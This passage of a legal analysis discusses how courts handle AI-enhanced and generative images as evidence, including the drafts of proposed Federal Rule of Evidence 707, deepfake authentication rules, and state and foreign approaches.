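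The test should include the people who use the program. Suppose examiners have 1,000 number plates that are difficult to read. With conventional methods, they give a complete reading of 100 and get 95 right. With generative images, they give a complete reading of 500 and get 300 right. The program more than triples the number of correct readings, but it also raises the share of wrong ones from 5 to 40 per cent. Detectives who check every lead against other evidence might welcome the extra readings despite the errors, but jurors who see one sharp plate could not tell that it came from the method with the higher error rate.

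Tests on faces need separate results for different groups of people. Resch notes that a December 2024 US Justice Department report recommended both demographic bias assessments for AI-based forensic tools and records of their training data. Test results apply only to the version and settings the laboratory tested. A company that runs its model online can replace it at any time, so the laboratory would need a fixed copy, and a defence expert would need access to the same copy.

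### What a complete refusal would cost

Some people think the profession is too cautious and that refusing generative tools throws away useful evidence. SWGDE warned policymakers in 2021 against indiscriminate bans on AI, although it was writing about privacy and police use of tools such as facial recognition. The license plate experiments by Nascimento and colleagues give this view some support because super-resolution let software read many more of the distant plates. The additional readings could lead police to a culprit or away from an innocent driver.

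Defendants have a particular reason to object to a rule that excludes everything short of near-certainty. In *Puloka* the defence wanted to show the enhanced video, and defendants often have less money for experts than the state. They also need to prove less. Suppose the prosecution says the van at the warehouse was the defendant's, and a well-tested program gives an 80 per cent chance that the plate was a different one. This would be too weak to convict the other van's owner, but it might well create a reasonable doubt about the defendant. Under such a rule, the jury would not hear it.

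The US Supreme Court has dealt with a similar problem in testimony after hypnosis, which can also add false detail. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), a woman accused of killing her husband remembered, after hypnosis, that her finger had not been on the trigger. An expert found that the gun was defective and could fire when struck. Arkansas courts excluded all testimony of this kind, but the Supreme Court held that they could not apply a blanket ban to a defendant's own account. The decision concerned a defendant's right to testify, so it does not create a right to show AI-enhanced video. But the gun's defect gave the court a way to check her memory, and a vehicle's colour or a second camera can sometimes support an enhanced number plate in the same way.

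The argument is much stronger for tested software than for generated images. An examiner could give the jury a list of possible license plates from validated plate-reading software, along with the software's error rate, without showing them a generated image.

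## Proposed Federal Rule 707 and other legal rules

Most of the guidance for examiners is voluntary, but a rule of evidence binds the judge. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707, on "machine-generated evidence", for public comment. Under the rule, a party would have to prove that a machine's output is reliable even when no expert testifies about it. The drafting committee has since rewritten the rule and has not decided whether federal courts need it.

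### Output without an expert

Rule 702 already requires an expert's methods to be reliable, including any software the expert relied on. The drafters were concerned about parties who call no expert. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. That witness isn't giving an expert opinion, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. A party may not even need a witness, because Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate to authenticate a computer's output. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help either, because its usual remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

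The existing Rule 901(b)(9), on authenticating the output of a process, requires evidence that the process produces an accurate result, but only to the low standard of proof that applies to authentication. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a proposal by Professor Imwinkelried to repeal this provision because it confuses authentication with reliability. The committee's reporter agreed that it confuses the two but advised against repeal because repealing the rule might disrupt the authentication of simpler machine evidence.

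The text published for comment in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* had two sentences. The first covered machine-generated evidence offered without an expert that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The judge would decide whether a person giving the machine's answer from the witness stand would have to be an expert. If so, the output would have to meet the same four requirements as expert testimony. The second sentence exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

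### Seventy comments and a new draft

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because, as its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains, AI output often works like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

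Opponents doubted that the rule was needed. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft, arguing that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative needs. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

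The Washington Legal Foundation raised another objection in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), warning that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Parties could read a rule that sets out how to offer AI output without an expert as an invitation to do so. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her answer is convincing as long as the new requirements are harder to meet than the old ones.

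Commenters were more critical of the wording. Most thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, found the exemption for simple instruments confusing because the committee's example, a mercury thermometer, isn't a machine that generates anything.

In May 2026 the committee settled on a new draft, which makes four main changes:

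- It covers "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.
- The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain it, though a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- That party must give the other side reasonable notice.
- An exemption for facts that a court can accept without proof replaces the one for simple instruments.

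The committee did not send this version out for comment because it first wanted technology experts to examine the draft and help it decide whether any rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Since federal rule changes normally take effect on 1 December, that means 2029 at the earliest.

Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether this draft and a separate one on deepfakes were needed. Neither draft appears to have been approved by early December. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

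### A brightened frame, an enlargement and a restoration

The table applies both drafts of Rule 707 to three versions of the same surveillance frame.

| Exhibit | Would Rule 707 apply if no expert testified? | Does Rule 702 already apply? | What the party would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened frame | Almost certainly not | Only to an expert's opinion about it | The original and the adjustment made |
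| Bicubic enlargement | Arguably under the 2025 draft, probably not under the 2026 draft | Yes, if an analyst vouches for the method | The original, the formula and the scale |
| Generative restoration | Yes, under either draft | Yes, if an expert presents it; otherwise disputed | That the program is reliable on recordings like this one |

Neither the 2025 draft of Rule 707 nor the 2026 draft would apply if a police officer lightened a dark doorway in a frame by adjusting every pixel in the same way. The new frame is literally machine-generated, but the 2025 draft wouldn't cover it because the officer doesn't need to be an expert to testify that she made a picture lighter. The 2026 draft wouldn't either, because the software predicts nothing. If an analyst then testifies that the shape in the doorway is a rifle, Rule 702 governs that opinion.

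The enlargement is harder to classify. Explaining where the extra pixels came from takes some technical knowledge, and the judge in the Rittenhouse trial wanted an expert before he would allow pinch-to-zoom. A lawyer could have used the 2025 draft to make the same objection in federal court, though that reading, taken literally, would cover every courtroom screen that resizes a video to fit. Under the 2026 draft, the lawyer would have to argue that a pixel calculated from its neighbours is a prediction, and a judge would probably reject that argument when the calculation uses a fixed formula. Even if the rule applied, the proponent could easily satisfy it, since the formula is public and other software can repeat the calculation.

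A generative restoration fits both drafts, because a person who looked at a dozen grey pixels and told the jury they showed a short-barrelled pistol would need to be an expert, and the detail the model adds is a prediction. Rule 707 would not have changed the result in *Puloka*, even in a federal court, because the defence presented the Topaz video through an expert witness. The rule would matter more when a bystander or a detective runs a clip through an app and the lawyer plays the result without an expert.

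The proponent would then have to show that the image helps the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the method is reliable, and that the method was applied reliably in this case. Sufficient data could be the hardest to show. If a phone and a pistol would have left the same pixels in the recording, the data are insufficient to tell them apart, however good the model is.

For the other requirements, the committee's draft note lists factors for judges to examine, including whether the training data represent the case at hand, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether independent evaluators can get access to it. The Topaz video would have done badly on these factors, because the company keeps its training data secret and the defence had neither validation tests nor logs.

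The note also says that judges should usually exclude output from systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. A party can overcome the problem by having an expert explain the training and by producing validation studies that establish a low error rate. Jerian would exclude such images altogether. The committee's approach is better because it lets measured accuracy make up for a lack of explanation.

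Even under the new draft, an expert could satisfy the judge before trial, and the jury could then see the image without hearing from any expert. The committee suggests telling jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error. Experiments on warnings and instructions suggest that this would remove only part of the image's influence. For a restored image, the judge should require the expert to testify at trial too.

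### Is it fake, or is it wrong?

The committee's working draft of Rule 901(c) covers disputes in which one party presents a recording as genuine and the other says that generative AI fabricated all or part of it. An honestly labelled restoration raises a different dispute, about accuracy, because it is what its owner says it is.

A party who claims a recording is fake would first have to produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find fabrication. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. Testimony from someone who was there would ordinarily not be enough at that stage, because a witness can sincerely mistake a good fake for a real recording. The Iowa defendant in *State v. Amyda* would probably have failed at the first step, since he had no evidence that anyone had altered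 the video.

Both drafts could apply to the same clip if a party sharpens a phone video with a generative program and presents it as the original. The reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed listing facts that could support a challenge. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, these include anomalous metadata, a missing native file and the proponent's known use of generative tools. The note that Topaz writes into its files would be good initial support for a challenge. If the party then admits the processing, the question becomes whether the program is reliable. But the draft on fabricated evidence doesn't define "fabricated", so it is unclear whether it covers an honest attempt at enhancement or a photograph that a phone sharpened automatically.

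The committee thinks Rule 901 does not need this amendment for now but wants to keep a draft ready. In a survey of federal judges early in 2026, only 15 of the 931 who responded, or 1.6 per cent, said a litigant in their court had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That figure excludes fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a federal indictment in Texas based on audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated, possibly without AI. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the committee learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

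### Disclosure in Louisiana, corroboration in New York

Louisiana instead puts the duty on lawyers: Act 250 of 2025, which amended the state's Code of Civil Procedure, requires them to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer breaks the rule by offering an item without disclosing that it is false or "artificially manipulated", if the lawyer knew or should have known that it was.

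This disclosure rule suits enhanced video well. It gives the opposing lawyer the information needed to ask for the original and challenge the software, without banning the sharpened clip or requiring an expert. The phrase "artificially manipulated" might also cover a brightened frame, but a lawyer can disclose a brightness adjustment in one sentence. The rule has two main limits. It is a rule of civil procedure, while many disputes over enhanced images arise in criminal cases. A lawyer also may not know what a client's phone or a witness's app did to a file.

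A New York bill, A1338, would go much further. It distinguishes between evidence that AI "created" by producing new information from existing information and evidence that AI "processed" by drawing a conclusion. For both kinds, the proponent would have to establish that the specific use of AI was reliable and accurate. Created evidence would also need substantial support from independent, admissible evidence.

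Under those definitions, a list of possible readings from plate-reading software looks like a conclusion, while a restored picture of the plate looks like new information. This distinction fits the risks, since the picture could more easily mislead a jury. The corroboration requirement is a sensible safeguard against a prosecution based on an invented plate number. It is harder to justify against a defendant, who may need the image because he has little other evidence for his account, and who only has to raise a reasonable doubt.

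California's legislature passed SB 11, which would have required the state's Judicial Council to study AI's effect on evidence and develop any necessary court rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

### Australia, Europe and Canada

In New South Wales, the Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, restricts the use of generative AI in preparing evidence. A witness may not use it to generate the content of an affidavit, and the affidavit must state that it was not used for this. Parties need the court's permission to use it for an exhibit to an affidavit or the content of an expert's report. An expert who gets permission must disclose which parts of the report relied on it and keep records of how she used it.

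Although the practice note is mainly about written evidence, its definition of generative AI includes programs that create images, so an analyst who wanted to put a restored face in her report would probably have to ask the court first. A judge would then consider the dispute early, while there is still time to find the original file or test the software. But permission to use a program doesn't establish that its output is accurate, and the note sets no error rate.

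The European Union's AI Act regulates AI tools and leaves admissibility to national courts. It classes AI systems as high-risk if law enforcement authorities use them to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions. Developers of these systems must meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The category clearly covers a deepfake detector used by police, but arguably not a program that sharpens a face, because that program changes the evidence instead of evaluating it. Software used by a defence lawyer is also outside the category.

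Another part of the Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic images in a machine-readable way. It exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially alter the input and systems that the law authorizes for investigating crime. If a consumer app turned a smudge into a pistol, the image would seem to need the mark, but it might not if a police tool made the same change.

Canada is moving towards its own rules. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports on updated guidance for federally appointed judges. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November.

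### Who pays for reliability

The main argument for relying on existing rules is that judges can already do most of what Rule 707 would require. In *Puloka*, for example, McCullough excluded the video without any special rule on AI. A federal judge applying Rule 702 could already use the committee's list of questions. Special rules also become outdated, since a definition of AI drafted in 2026 would have to fit the software of 2029 and later.

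The argument that there are too few cases to justify a rule is weaker. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a few commenters thought that AI evidence offered without an expert was not yet a problem. But nobody has a good way to count such exhibits, since courts never issue written rulings on many of them.

The November 2025 report from the University of Colorado's Visual Evidence Lab addresses that problem. It recommends the federated database of video exhibits mentioned earlier, better labelling and storage of video, visual training for judges, and safeguards against the misuse of AI. None of these proposals would determine whether a particular image is admissible, but the database would let researchers find out how often judges admit enhanced video and whether similar cases get similar rulings. The committee would need that information to judge whether a rule is worth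 having.

Rule 707 could both help and hurt defendants who can't afford experts. Currently, when the prosecution offers AI output through a police officer, the defence may have to hire an expert to challenge it. The rule would make the prosecution prove reliability first, which probably explains much of the support from civil liberties groups. But a defendant who wants to offer AI output would ordinarily have to provide the expert himself, while the prosecution can often use a government laboratory. In federal court, the defendant can ask the judge for public money if he can show that the expert is necessary.

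Suppose an analyst charges $300 an hour and needs 60 hours to film staged scenes, degrade them to match a recording, run the software and count the errors. Few defendants could pay the $18,000 bill. If a public laboratory did the work once and lawyers in 100 similar cases used the results, it would cost $180 per case. The 2026 draft lets validation studies replace an expert, but only in "exceptional circumstances". Judges should be able to accept independent studies in ordinary cases too, if the studies closely match the recording in dispute and both sides can examine them.
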